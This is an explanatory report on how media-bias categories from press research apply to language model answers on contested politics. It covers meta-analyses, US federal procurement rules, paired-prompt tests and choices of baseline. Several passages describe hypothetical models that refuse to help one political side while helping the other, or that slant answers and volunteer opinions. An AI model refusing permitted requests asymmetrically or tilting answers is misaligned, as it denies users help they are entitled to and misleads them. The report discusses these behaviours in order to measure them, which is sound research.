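# Gatekeeping, coverage and statement bias in language model answers on contested politics

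## The three kinds of press bias and how a language model comes to answer

Media bias is a systematic tilt in the way news organisations choose and present events. Communication researchers have spent decades measuring its partisan form, favour towards one party or candidate over another, and a common way of dividing it up comes from a review of American election news. D'Alessio and Allen (2000), in *Media bias in presidential elections*, pooled 59 quantitative studies of campaigns since 1948 and sorted the measurements under three names: gatekeeping bias, coverage bias and statement bias. (They found little of any of them, apart from small tilts on network television.)

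Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer political questions, and critics accuse them of political bias much as earlier critics accused newspapers. The three kinds of press bias were defined for newspapers and may not fit language models. A newspaper editor picks the day's stories and prints one version for everybody, while a chat assistant's user picks the subject and the model writes a new answer each time someone asks.

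### What the three names mean

Suppose two presidential candidates, a governor from one party and a senator from the other, each give a speech about housing on the same day, and a city newspaper has a reporter at both.

D'Alessio and Allen define gatekeeping bias as a preference for selecting stories from one party over the other. For example, a newspaper runs the governor's speech and drops the senator's. One dropped story doesn't prove bias, since the page may have been full, but editors who keep dropping the senator's events throughout the campaign are showing gatekeeping bias.

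Coverage bias concerns how much space each side gets. The paper reports both speeches, but the governor gets 900 words and a photograph on the front page while the senator gets 150 words on page fourteen. Coverage bias is typically measured by article length and minutes of television time, according to *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov, Sencar and colleagues, 2021), a review of software that rates news outlets.

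Statement bias is how favourable the coverage is to one side. A newspaper can give two speeches 500 words each on the same page and still show this bias if it writes that the governor "set out a detailed plan" while the senator "tried to revive a sagging campaign". Nakov and colleagues describe statement bias as journalists putting their own attitudes or opinions into the news. This is narrower than the original wording, because a report can favour a candidate without containing an opinion. The same survey cites earlier work on news photographs, in which a smiling candidate at a podium, shot at eye level before a cheering crowd, counts as better treatment than a frowning candidate shot alone and from above. The broader definition suits language models better, because an answer can favour one side without stating a view.

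An outlet can be fair on one of these counts and biased on another. It can give two campaigns equal word counts and still call one of them "sagging". More space also doesn't necessarily favour its subject, since 900 words on the front page don't help a senator if they report that prosecutors are investigating him or her. Anyone counting stories or words therefore also has to assess their tone to tell whom an imbalance helped.

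The line between gatekeeping and coverage also depends on what the researcher counts. Dropping the senator's speech is gatekeeping if the unit is the story. If the unit is the whole newspaper, the same decision gives the senator zero words, which is an extreme case of coverage bias. Press researchers can usually settle this by counting stories, but a model's answer has no such ready-made unit.

Every sentence in the housing example could be accurate. Nakov and colleagues quote a 1973 definition by Stevenson and co-workers, who treated bias as imbalance of coverage "rather than as a departure from truth". Stevenson's group chose this definition because a researcher can measure departure from truth only where an accurate record of the event exists, such as a trial transcript.

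Some authors use the term "selection bias" for gatekeeping bias. The political communication scholar Tim Groeling contrasts it with "presentation bias", which is roughly the difference between what to cover and how to cover it. Eberl, Boomgaarden and Wagner (2015), in *One Bias Fits All?*, distinguish visibility bias (how prominent political actors are), tonality bias (how the coverage evaluates them) and agenda bias (how far parties get to address the issues they prefer). Visibility bias is close to coverage bias, and tonality bias to statement bias. Agenda bias matches gatekeeping only loosely, since a newspaper could report every one of the senator's speeches and still cut the passages on the senator's favourite issue. In the Austrian election of 2013, Eberl and colleagues found that tonality and agenda bias had substantial effects on party preferences while visibility bias had no clear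 effect, which is a good reason not to combine them into a single score. From here on, this report uses D'Alessio and Allen's terms.

### Where a model's answer comes from

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model on a very large body of text until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model that has only been pretrained continues text in the style of its sources, so it may follow a question about immigration with a newspaper column or a forum argument. The mix of political writing that the developers collected affects which continuation is likely.

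Alignment training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those that people wrote as examples, that raters chose as the better of two, or that an automatic reward scored highly. Habits such as declining certain requests, listing the arguments on both sides or withholding an opinion mostly come from this stage.

When somebody uses the model, its answer also depends on the system prompt and, in some products, on web search. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running the service places before the user's message, usually where the user can't see it. It may include a rule about politics, so the same model can handle the same question differently in two products. A product with web search adds the pages it finds to the text from which the model predicts its answer, so a search engine has already done part of the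 selecting.

The last ingredient is chance. At each step the model assigns every candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

then draws one token at random according to them. The number $T$, the temperature, sets how adventurous the draw is: a low value concentrates the probability on the top candidate and a high one spreads it out. The chosen token joins the text and the next step starts from there, so an early draw can send two answers to the same question down different roads. One opens with wages, the other with refugees.

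This makes slant hard to detect from a few answers. If a model's openings are perfectly balanced, with exactly half of its answers starting with the case for cutting immigration, a tester who collects ten answers will measure that share with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/10}$, or about 0.16. Seven openings out of ten on one side would be unremarkable. With a hundred answers the standard error falls to 0.05, and seventy out of a hundred would be strong evidence of a tilt. Public complaints usually rely on a screenshot of one objectionable answer, which shows that the model can produce it but is little evidence of how often it does.

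An outsider sees only the finished answer and generally can't tell which stage biased it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget on purchasing language models, allows agencies to request information on each of several stages, which are pretraining and later training, system prompts, content filters, and changes made by resellers who did not develop the model.

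### One question through all three kinds

A contested political question is one on which informed people divide by values or party, such as "Should the country cut immigration?" Two people can agree on every figure about arrivals, wages and rents and still disagree on the answer, because one cares more about the people who want to come and the other more about the pace of change at home. "How many residence permits did the government issue last year?" is a settled factual question whose answer is in a register, so a wrong answer from a model is an error regardless of which party it favors.

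A question that good records can settle is factual even if partisans quarrel over it, so disagreement alone does not make a question contested in this sense. Many questions are mixed. Evidence can address whether immigration lowers wages, but the answer may vary with the group of workers and the period, and many people hear it as an argument for one side of the larger immigration debate. A tester therefore has to check the facts in an answer separately from its balance.

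A user can also ask a model the question about cutting immigration. The tilts described below are all against cutting it, but only to keep the example consistent, and each could as easily go the other way.

A model shows gatekeeping bias when it excludes something on one side of a dispute. An answer about immigration might mention labour shortages, an ageing population and the duty to refugees but omit rents and the position of low-paid workers. It might cite four think tanks, all from one camp. The model might also refuse to help a user who wants arguments for cutting immigration, though it readily helps one who wants arguments against. Because the user has already chosen the topic, a model mostly excludes arguments, sources and requests, whereas a newspaper excludes stories. This is also the hardest kind of bias for a reader to spot, because a polite and accurate answer gives no sign that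 an argument is missing.

An answer with coverage bias would include both cases, but give the case against a cut four paragraphs with figures and a worked example, and the case for it two sentences. Coverage bias also includes differences in effort, such as when a user asks for a campaign speech from each side and receives one finished speech and one outline.

An answer can show statement bias even when it gives both cases equal length and detail. It may present the arguments against a cut as what "research shows" and those for it as "fears". It may also end by calling a cut a mistake, which is an open stance, meaning a position for or against a policy. Real answers will often tilt in more than one way at once. For example, if one side gets only a sentence beginning "some people worry that", its treatment is both short and faintly dismissive.

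Developers already use similar categories. In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* reported the company's finding that when bias appeared, it was most often personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or charged language that escalated the user's emotions. Personal opinion is statement bias, and asymmetric coverage, at least by its name, is what press researchers call coverage bias.

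### Paired prompts and grader models

A single answer about immigration is hard to judge because there is no standard for how long or how warm it should be. Testers therefore use paired prompts, which differ only in the political side they concern. For example, one prompt asks for a persuasive essay in favour of halving immigration, and the other asks for one in favour of doubling it. If the model refuses only one request, that suggests gatekeeping bias. A large difference in length or detail suggests coverage bias, and repeated disclaimers in only one essay suggest statement bias. Testers need to run each pair several times because sampling makes the model's answers vary.

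Paired prompts also appear in US government documents. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a July 2025 executive order on federal purchases published in the Federal Register, includes an informal one. It lists among its complaints a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied with the same request for people of other races. OMB gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as its example of a bias test.

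A serious test can produce thousands of answers, so testers often give the scoring to a grader model, a second language model with written instructions on what to look for. *Does Welsh Media Need a Review?* (Parry-Jones, 2026) applies this method to Nation.Cymru, a Welsh news site, and shows how it works and where it goes wrong. A small program first flagged passages that mentioned a party in loaded language. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 then decided whether the loaded language was aimed at that party and, if so, scored it on a five-point scale from −1 to +1.

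A harsh word near a party's name is not always aimed at that party. In "Plaid criticised the devastating policy", the party, Plaid Cymru, is the one speaking. Without the check on aim, the study would have attributed 33.4% of the flagged mentions to the wrong target. Parry-Jones then reviewed 50 of the grader's decisions by hand and agreed with 92% of them, though with so small a sample the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. The mistakes tended to occur in passages that named several parties, as a model's answer comparing two parties will.

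Parry-Jones measured only statement bias, reasoning that coverage and gatekeeping bias are difficult to measure with a single outlet and require data from others. Language models are easier to study than newspapers in this respect because a tester can swap the parties in a request and send it to a model as often as the budget allows, but can't make Nation.Cymru report the same speech twice with the parties swapped.

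### The US rules on "woke" AI

Measuring political bias in language models gained legal weight in the United States on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on federal purchases. Under the text in the Federal Register, agencies may buy only language models developed in line with two principles. "Truth-seeking" applies to requests for factual information or analysis. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order does not regulate the private market, but a vendor that loses a federal contract for noncompliance may have to pay to remove its model.

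OMB followed with guidance on 11 December 2025, giving agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance lapses after two years unless the director extends it. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The order still binds agencies, but they have applied it unevenly. The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, introduced a standard contract clause on 19 October 2026 after cutting most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and the government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Formal rulemaking is still to come, according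 to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The Pentagon has been stricter. Its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told acquisition leaders on 20 October that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and sent them template contract language, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

"Unsolicited ideological content" sounds most like gatekeeping, since it concerns what a model brings up without being asked. But Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026) in *'Hallelujah'* that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and that different people could understand "ideological" very differently.

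## What studies of the press found about each kind

Researchers were measuring slant in election news long before language models existed. D'Alessio and Allen cite a study of San Francisco newspapers from 1954. A typical study follows a few outlets through one campaign. Eveland and Shah (2003) reviewed the field in *The Impact of Individual and Interpersonal Factors on Perceived News Media Bias* and noted that some studies find a liberal bias and others a conservative one.

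D'Alessio and Allen tried to settle the matter with a meta-analysis, a method that converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. They compared the proportions of material favouring Democrats and Republicans. An invented case shows how such a comparison can work. One study counts 630 column inches on the Democrat and 570 on the Republican. Another times the evening news and gets 48 minutes and 52 minutes. Nobody can average inches with minutes, but an analyst can turn each result into a difference in shares,

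$$d = \frac{D - R}{D + R},$$

where $D$ and $R$ are the amounts for the two parties. The first study gives $d = +0.05$, a five-point lead for the Democrat, and the second gives $-0.04$. The analyst then takes a weighted average,

$$\bar d = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

in which bigger studies get larger weights $w_i$ because chance distorts them less. If the newspaper study counts three times as much as the television study, the average is about $+0.03$. Counts of stories or of favourable remarks fit the same formula, so gatekeeping, coverage and statement bias can each have an average of their own.

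D'Alessio and Allen found no significant bias in newspapers, either overall or in any of the three kinds separately, according to a passage of their paper quoted by Poynter (2016). Bias in newsmagazines was virtually zero. Network television was the exception, with small coverage and statement biases that the researchers considered measurable but "probably insubstantial".

Later summaries don't always match this. Eveland and Shah write that the meta-analysis found no significant coverage bias in any medium, but found small statement biases, liberal in television news and conservative in newsmagazines. Both versions describe the biases as small. The accounts of newsmagazines may be compatible, since a bias can have a direction and still be close to zero. The accounts of television coverage are harder to reconcile, and the paper's own abstract is the better authority on that point.

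"No significant bias" is also a weaker finding than "no bias". An average of $+0.02$ with a standard error of 0.02 isn't significantly different from zero, but it is compatible with a true five-point lead for the Democrat.

*Media Bias in Presidential Election Coverage 1948-2008* (D'Alessio, 2012) extended the earlier paper's analysis to 99 studies and again found no aggregate partisan bias, with small and mostly insubstantial biases in particular areas. The book covers the same elections as the earlier paper plus the next three, so the two probably share many studies, and I would treat the book as an update more than as independent confirmation.

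In the book, D'Alessio also concludes that *The New York Times* is not the most liberal paper in America and that Fox News is substantially more conservative in its news coverage than the broadcast networks. He treats a news organisation as at once a journalistic body, a business, a political actor and a piece of property, and argues that these roles can push its coverage in opposite directions.

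### How opposite tilts cancel

Fox can be substantially conservative even if the press has an aggregate bias of zero, because tilts in opposite directions cancel. In an invented example, two papers, the Courier and the Herald, each run 400 stories about a race for governor. The Courier runs 240 about the Democrat and 160 about the Republican, and the Herald does the reverse. The Democrat's share is 60% in one paper and 40% in the other, so the average is exactly 50%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. An analyst who pooled the two papers would correctly report, with some confidence, that they show no aggregate bias, even though neither gave its readers balanced coverage.

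The analyst can catch this by looking at the spread. The two shares differ by 20 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance is a very poor explanation. Accounting for readership can also remove the apparent balance. If the Courier has three times as many readers as the Herald, the Democrat's share in the average reader's paper is 55%.

News outlets differ in how favorably they cover the same candidate. In 2016 Fox treated Donald Trump much more kindly, and Hillary Clinton more harshly, than mainstream outlets did, according to Patterson (2020). Coverage that is balanced over half a century can also favor one side in a single year. A study by the Committee of Concerned Journalists, published by Pew Research Center (2000), found that in key weeks of September and October 2000 George W. Bush was twice as likely as Al Gore to get positive coverage.

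Tilts in coverage can also cancel out over a campaign. In *Balancing Act*, Weikert (2013) coded every *NBC Nightly News* broadcast and *New York Times* article from the general election periods of 1996, 2000, 2004 and 2008. The advantage in the amount of coverage kept passing from one candidate to the other. In 2012, coverage of Barack Obama became more negative after the first debate and coverage of Mitt Romney more positive, but The American Prospect reported that their average tone over the whole autumn was almost identical. Voters who paid attention for only part of that autumn could still have seen unbalanced coverage.

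The three kinds of bias can also offset one another. Eveland and Shah describe a study of print coverage of the four elections from 1984 to 1996. It found that incumbents received most of the coverage, but the tone did not favour them.

Cancellation doesn't explain every null result. In *Measuring Media Bias*, Covert (2007) applied the same analysis to coverage of crime, the environment, gender and poverty from 1975 to 2000 in *Time*, *Newsweek*, the conservative *National Review* and the liberal *Progressive*. The two mainstream magazines differed starkly from the partisan ones and showed little evidence of significant bias in either direction. This is better evidence of balance than a pooled average, because the study examined magazines individually and its measure could detect slant in those known to have it.

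### One model in place of many newspapers

Outlets can also do more harm when they tilt the same way. VoxEU's *Fair and balanced after all* says media bias could have widespread and lasting political effects if owners, editors or journalists drive it, most outlets share its direction, and the media have some power to persuade. The Courier and the Herald may each give their readers a distorted picture, but the distortions don't all push the electorate the same way.

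Suppose everyone in the city drops both papers and asks the same chat assistant about the race, and the assistant gives the Democrat 52% of the space. Each reader now gets more balanced coverage than before, but the city as a whole gets a slight tilt, whereas the two papers had offset each other. A small bias in a widely used model can matter more than a larger one in a newspaper if it persuades people and competing models don't tilt the other way. A test that averages several companies' models would miss this problem, since few people consult all of them.

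Opposite biases can also cancel out within one model. It might favour the left on immigration and the right on taxes, and average zero across the two topics. It might also favour whichever side a user seems to support, which would look neutral when averaged over all users even though people on each side were getting answers slanted their way. Testers need to report results by topic and by type of user before combining them.

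### The stories that never ran

Gatekeeping bias is hard to study because researchers can read everything a newspaper printed but rarely have a list of what its editors rejected. Groeling calls the missing material the "unobserved population".

Nobody can tell from a network's broadcasts alone whether it prefers polls that are bad for the president, because that depends on which polls were available. Suppose it broadcasts 12 bad polls and 6 good ones. If 24 bad polls and 12 good ones were available, it broadcast half of each and showed no preference. If 12 of each were available, it broadcast every bad poll and only half of the good ones.

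Groeling studied a case in which the available stories were on record: the presidential approval polls that ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox News commission themselves. He compared these polls with the ones the networks reported on their evening news programmes between January 1997 and February 2008. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* reports that CBS was 35% less likely to report a five-point drop in Bill Clinton's approval than a similar rise. For George W. Bush, it was 33% more likely to report the drop than the rise. Fox's *Special Report* was 67% less likely to report a rise than a drop for Clinton, and 36% more likely to report a rise than a drop for Bush.

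The comparison between presidents matters because journalists may simply prefer bad news. A network that did would favour reporting falling polls under both men, but CBS and Fox each reversed their preference when the presidency changed party. Groeling concluded that ABC, CBS and NBC all had a pro-Democratic bias, though its statistical significance varied, and that Fox had a pro-Republican bias, which was significant in the most controlled of his three models.

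The design is still limited, because approval polls are a small part of political news and the two presidencies differed in more than party. Editors of any politics may have found a drop in Bush's approval during the Iraq war more newsworthy than a drop in Clinton's during an economic boom.

Researchers can also get around the problem by creating the stories themselves. Good Authority's *Journalists may be liberal but this doesn't affect which candidates they choose* describes an experiment that began with a survey sent to more than 13,000 political journalists at American newspapers. The researchers also emailed the journalists to request an interview on behalf of a purported candidate for a state legislature. They randomly assigned each journalist to hear from either a liberal or a conservative candidate.

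The Batten School's *Batten's John Holbein suggests claims of ideological bias among the media may* reports that the journalists studied were as likely to respond to very conservative candidates as to very progressive ones. They also showed no extra interest in candidates who shared their ideology, even though the average journalist was to the left of Obama. In this study, journalists' personal opinions didn't carry over into decisions about whom to cover.

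Groeling's result and this one don't necessarily conflict. He studied what four television networks aired about presidents, while the experiment measured newspaper journalists' replies to unknown candidates for minor office. Answering an email also doesn't guarantee a published story, since an editor could still drop the interview.

The email experiment is similar in design to a paired-prompt test of a language model. Such a test solves the problem of the unobserved population for refusals, because the tester knows every request the model received, but not for omitted arguments. To say that an answer about immigration left out the argument about rents, a tester needs an independent list of the arguments it could have included.

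### Studies that found slant in particular outlets

In 2005, the political scientist Tim Groseclose and the economist Jeffrey Milyo published the best-known study to find a liberal press. They compared the think tanks and policy groups that news outlets cited with those that members of Congress cited. In *The Balanced US Press*, Puglisi and Snyder (2015) describe this as one of three broad approaches to measuring slant, in which an outlet counts as Republican-leaning if it sounds like Republican politicians and Democratic-leaning if it sounds like Democratic ones.

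Groseclose and Milyo gave each legislator a score $x$ from voting records, with higher scores for more liberal voting. In their model, the probability that a legislator's citation goes to think tank $j$ is

$$P(j \mid x) = \frac{e^{a_j + b_j x}}{\sum_k e^{a_k + b_k x}}.$$

Here $a_j$ reflects how often everyone cites the think tank, and $b_j$ reflects how much more often liberals cite it. The researchers estimate these values from legislators' votes and citations. They can then find the score $x$ that best explains a newspaper's citations, as if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

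Suppose there are two think tanks, the Left Institute and the Right Institute. Legislators who score 80 cite the Left Institute three times as often as the Right Institute, and legislators who score 20 do the opposite. A newspaper that cites both equally scores 50. One that cites the Left Institute 60 times and the Right Institute 40 times scores about 61.

Groseclose and Milyo applied the method to 20 major outlets and placed all but *The Washington Times* and Fox's *Special Report* to the left of the average legislator. *Scientific American* reported that even the news pages of *The Wall Street Journal* scored slightly to the left of the average Democrat.

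Nyhan (2012) accepts that most American journalists are liberal and vote Democratic, but denies that this shows an overwhelming liberal bias in their work. Reporters' preferences are one of many influences on the news, and professional norms limit their effect. He also notes that earlier studies of presidential campaigns had generally not found a consistent partisan bias, which makes Groseclose and Milyo's result an outlier that needs explaining.

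One possible explanation is that the method treats reporters and legislators as if they cited think tanks for the same reasons. A senator usually quotes one to support a position, while a reporter may quote one because its economist knows the subject and is available before the deadline. If the think tanks with the most accessible experts are also popular with Democrats, a reporter with no political aim would receive a liberal score. In D'Alessio and Allen's terms, the study mostly measures gatekeeping among sources and provides little information about how favourably an article treats either party.

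*Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, a critique of Groseclose's later book, also objects that he measures bias by distance from the centre of American political opinion, so an outlet can count as biased without distorting any facts.

Puglisi and Snyder reached a different result by comparing newspapers' endorsements on ballot propositions with citizens' votes. They found that the average American newspaper almost exactly matches the median voter in its state. This doesn't directly contradict Groseclose and Milyo, since endorsements come from the opinion pages and citizens are a different comparison group from legislators. It does show how much a finding that the press leans left depends on which part of the newspaper researchers measure and whom they compare it with.

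Economic news allows a narrower test because official statistics show what there was to report. American newspapers that usually endorse Democrats have given more coverage to high unemployment under Republican presidents than under Democratic ones, relative to newspapers that usually endorse Republicans. The pattern reverses for low unemployment. However, it is robust only among newspapers with high circulation or in large chains, and it doesn't appear in coverage of inflation, the budget deficit or the trade deficit.

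Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, used readers' judgments instead of citations or statistics, having 749 people classify 10,502 political articles from 15 major American outlets by topic and by how they treated each party. The outlets fell into the expected order from left to right, but they were closer together than most people believe. Apart from political scandals, they covered similar topics and treated both parties in a largely nonpartisan way. They showed slant mostly by criticising one side more, and seldom openly advocated for the other.

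That last finding matters for tests of language models because a tester who looks only for endorsements would miss an answer that never praises the left but includes more criticism of each proposal from the right.

### Which tilts move readers, and which they notice

Eberl and colleagues found in Austria that tone and the choice of issues affected party preferences, while prominence had no clear effect. In Weikert's American study, however, changes in candidates' standing in the polls were significantly related to changes in their share of coverage as well as to changes in tone.

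The settings may explain some of the difference. Austria has several competitive parties, whereas in an American presidential race a larger share for one candidate usually means a smaller share for the other. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in campaign data, because a candidate who is rising in the polls attracts reporters. The two studies give a tester good reason to measure tone and weaker reason to ignore length. Neither study measured how people respond to a chat assistant, whose answers they requested.

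Readers' impressions are a poor substitute for these measurements. In the hostile media effect, people strongly committed to one side see balanced news as tilted against them. Vallone, Ross and Lepper demonstrated the effect in 1985 with news coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre, as Eveland and Shah recount. Committed partisans were more likely than neutral viewers to perceive bias, and people who perceived bias tended to think it ran against their own position. Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther (2002), in *Hostile Media Perceptions*, found the same pattern during the 1997 strike at the delivery company UPS, when union supporters and company supporters both saw neutral coverage as biased against them.

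Across 34 studies the average effect is moderate, which by the usual convention means a correlation of roughly 0.3. It is larger among people more involved in the topic, but it also appears among those who are not very involved. There is no statistical evidence that it differs between newspapers and television, or between surveys and experiments.

Eveland and Shah suggest that people perceive bias in the news partly because of whom they talk to. To call a report biased, people need some idea of what an unbiased report would look like, and they may get it from friends who mostly agree with them. In their national survey, the total amount of political discussion was unrelated to perceived bias, but people who talked more with like-minded people perceived more bias. This link was stronger among Republicans than among Democrats.

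Perceptions of bias can also change when coverage of the candidates doesn't. The share of Americans who told pollsters that election news had a liberal bias rose from 12% in January 1988 to 43% in November 1996. Research that Eveland and Shah cite attributes the rise to growing news coverage of accusations of liberal bias, not to any change in how favourably the news treated the candidates.

All this complicates the use of human raters to judge a model's political answers. Let $b$ be the true tilt of an answer towards the Democrats, and suppose that Democratic raters underestimate it by $h_D$ while Republican raters overestimate it by $h_R$. With equal numbers of each, the average rating is

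$$\frac{(b - h_D) + (b + h_R)}{2} = b + \frac{h_R - h_D}{2}.$$

The errors cancel only if they are the same size. If $h_R$ is 0.6 and $h_D$ is 0.2, a balanced answer gets an average rating of 0.2 towards the Democrats, even though the tester recruited equally from both parties.

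## Unbiased compared with what

The calculation with the two groups of raters assumed that an answer has a true tilt, which could be zero, but someone first has to decide what counts as zero. We can measure that a model gives the Democrats 55% of the space, but to call it biased towards them we have to compare that share with a baseline, the distribution of attention or favour that would count as unbiased. If one side gets a share $s$ and the baseline gives it $q$, the slant is $s - q$. People who agree about $s$ can still disagree about which way the model leans if they choose different values of $q$.

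Most arguments about bias rely on one of three baselines. An equality baseline treats every side the same. A support baseline gives each side attention in line with its votes, seats or standing in the polls. An evidence baseline weighs each claim by the evidence for it.

### Equal treatment works best with two sides

For the two parties that D'Alessio and Allen compared, the obvious baseline for measuring bias is an even split. It suits American presidential elections well because two candidates seek the same office at the same time, usually nobody else can win, and voters divide fairly evenly between them. In the 13 elections from 1948 to 1996, the losing major party always took at least 38% of the two-party vote, and in nine of them it took more than 44%. Both parties won landslides, and the Democrats' share averaged about 48%, so a pooled study would get nearly the same answer whether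 it used equal shares or vote shares as its baseline.

Even this baseline has gaps. A comparison of Democrats with Republicans leaves out Ross Perot, who won 19% of the vote in 1992 but no states.

The problem is worse with five parties. Suppose three left-wing parties have 20%, 15% and 10% of the vote, and two right-wing parties have 35% and 20%. A chat assistant that gives each party a fifth of its answer gives the left 60% of the space for 45% of the vote. If it treats the two blocs equally instead, the left gets 50%. If the largest right-wing party then splits in two, equal treatment by party also gives the left 50%, although no voter has changed sides. Equal treatment depends on how many sides there are, which the parties often dispute.

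### Support as a baseline

Lin, Bagrow and Lazer (2011), in *More Voices Than Ever?*, made the baseline a setting that the analyst can change. They collected 57,221 news articles and 66,830 blog posts about members of the US Congress from the months around the 2010 midterm elections. They then scored each outlet by

$$\theta = \log\frac{n_D/n_R}{p/(1-p)},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of references to Democrats and Republicans, and $p$ is the share of references that the baseline gives to Democrats. A score of zero means no bias relative to that baseline, and a positive score means a tilt towards the Democrats.

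Democrats held roughly 60% of the seats. With that share as the baseline ($p = 0.6$), news coverage of senators scored −0.22, a Republican tilt. With $p = 0.5$, the same coverage scores about +0.19, a Democratic tilt. Both results are correct, because about 55% of the references went to Democrats, which is more than half but less than their share of seats. Lin and colleagues also tried a baseline using the share of the population that each party's legislators represented, and the Republican tilt roughly doubled, to −0.45.

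Changing the baseline from seat shares to an even split adds the same amount, $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$, to every outlet's score, so the gap between news and blogs doesn't change. Likewise, two people testing language models against different baselines can agree that one model is to the left of another, but they may disagree about which is less biased. A model that gives the Democrats 51% of its references is closer to an even split than one that gives them 57%, but further from their 60% share of seats.

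In a race with many candidates, it is hard to judge coverage without some measure of each candidate's support. An analysis by Harvard's Shorenstein Center found that mainstream outlets over-covered Donald Trump in the 2016 primaries and under-covered Bernie Sanders, as Childress (2016) reported for PBS. Both terms imply a right amount of coverage, which depends on the baseline. Sanders received much less coverage than Hillary Clinton, but in 2015 he received more than his standing in the polls warranted. Groeling told Scientific American that judging the disproportionate front-page coverage of Barack Obama also requires considering what journalists count as news.

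Coverage also affects support. An unknown candidate polls near zero, and coverage in proportion to the polls would keep the candidate there. In *Left Turn*, Groseclose puts the average American voter at around 50 on a scale where 100 is a left-wing Democrat, and estimates that the figure would be around 25 without media bias. His critics consider the model behind this estimate unsupported, but using public support as the baseline is circular even if the effect of coverage is small. If chat assistants persuade many of their users, public opinion will become a worse baseline for judging them.

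In *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, Justin Gross, Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Gelman base their objection to Groseclose's yardstick on a distinction that applies to any support baseline. They call misrepresenting the world direct bias, and failing to reflect the audience's opinions indirect bias. They compare indirect bias to a firm whose employees don't resemble the general population, which doesn't by itself prove that the firm discriminates. They also point out that Groseclose locates the centre partly through legislators and advocacy groups, which could be unrepresentative themselves.

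A language model's answer can also match public opinion on a point where most of the public is wrong. Under a support baseline, that answer would count as unbiased, while an accurate but unpopular one would count as biased.

### Evidence and false balance

Suppose a city is about to vote on a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre, and a resident asks a chat assistant whether shops there will lose trade. Suppose also that 60% of residents think the shops will, and that shops lost trade in two of the ten similar cities researchers have studied. The assistant gives half of its answer to each view.

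| Baseline | Share due to "shops will lose trade" | Verdict on a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 50% | Unbiased |
| Public support | 60% | 10 points too little |
| Evidence | 20% | 30 points too much |

The same answer can be judged balanced, biased against the charge's opponents or biased in their favour, depending on what it is compared with. Sampling more answers won't settle which judgment is right, because the disagreement is about which comparison to use.

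Critics call the fault in the last row false balance, or both-sidesism. The best-known study of it, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Climate scientists had by then largely agreed that humans were contributing. The Boykoffs argued that reporters had misled readers about the state of the science by following their profession's norm of balance.

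Defenders of balance can reply that agreement about the cause of warming doesn't settle what to do about it. An article on a carbon tax may need to present both parties' positions even if an article on the physics does not. This is right, but it narrows the objection more than it answers it, because the Boykoffs were counting claims about the cause.

Another reply is that dissenters can be newsworthy. If a senator who rejects climate science is about to vote on a climate bill, readers need to know what the senator thinks. Reporters can include the senator's view without implying it is as likely to be right as wrong, by adding a sentence on what most researchers have found.

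The hardest objection to answer is about who weighs the evidence. Experts are sometimes wrong, and in some fields most of them share a political outlook. If a developer can declare questions closed, it may wrongly close one that should have stayed open, and the mistake would reach a very large number of users at once. But never weighing the evidence doesn't avoid the problem, because giving each side equal space suggests to readers that the question is open. It seems more sensible to require strong evidence before calling a question closed, and to include in the answer how certain the evidence is.

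Word counts are a poor way to apply the evidence baseline, which is a better guide to what an answer should assert than to how long each part should be. A minority view may take longer to explain. The assistant could spend half of its answer on the two cities where shops lost trade and still be accurate, provided it reported that eight studies went the other way.

Evidence can't settle questions of value. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, criticised an early version of OpenAI's rules for its models as well-intentioned but crude both-sidesism, and recommended making models acutely aware of the difference between facts and values. For the congestion charge, a model would weigh the studies on trade and then treat the sides equally on whether cleaner air is worth the fee. But the baselines can conflict within a single answer. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how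 language models handle politics, mentions research in which training for truthfulness moved models to the left. That shift might be a correction on an evidence baseline even though it is a new bias on an equal-treatment baseline.

### Whether the two prompts in a pair are counterparts

Paired prompts have equal treatment built into them. The tester assumes that the two requests deserve answers of the same quality and warmth. If $m$ is the model's slant and $g$ is the difference that the requests themselves justify, the tester observes only

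$$\Delta = m + g,$$

and has to assume that $g$ is zero in order to read $\Delta$ as slant.

That assumption is sometimes safe. On election day in 2024, some people who asked Google where to vote for Harris got a panel for finding their polling place, while people who asked where to vote for Trump did not. A voter's polling place doesn't depend on which candidate they prefer, so $g$ was zero and the difference was a fault. Comparing the two searches revealed the unequal treatment but not its cause. Google explained that Harris is also the name of a county in Texas, which had triggered the panel, and fixed the problem.

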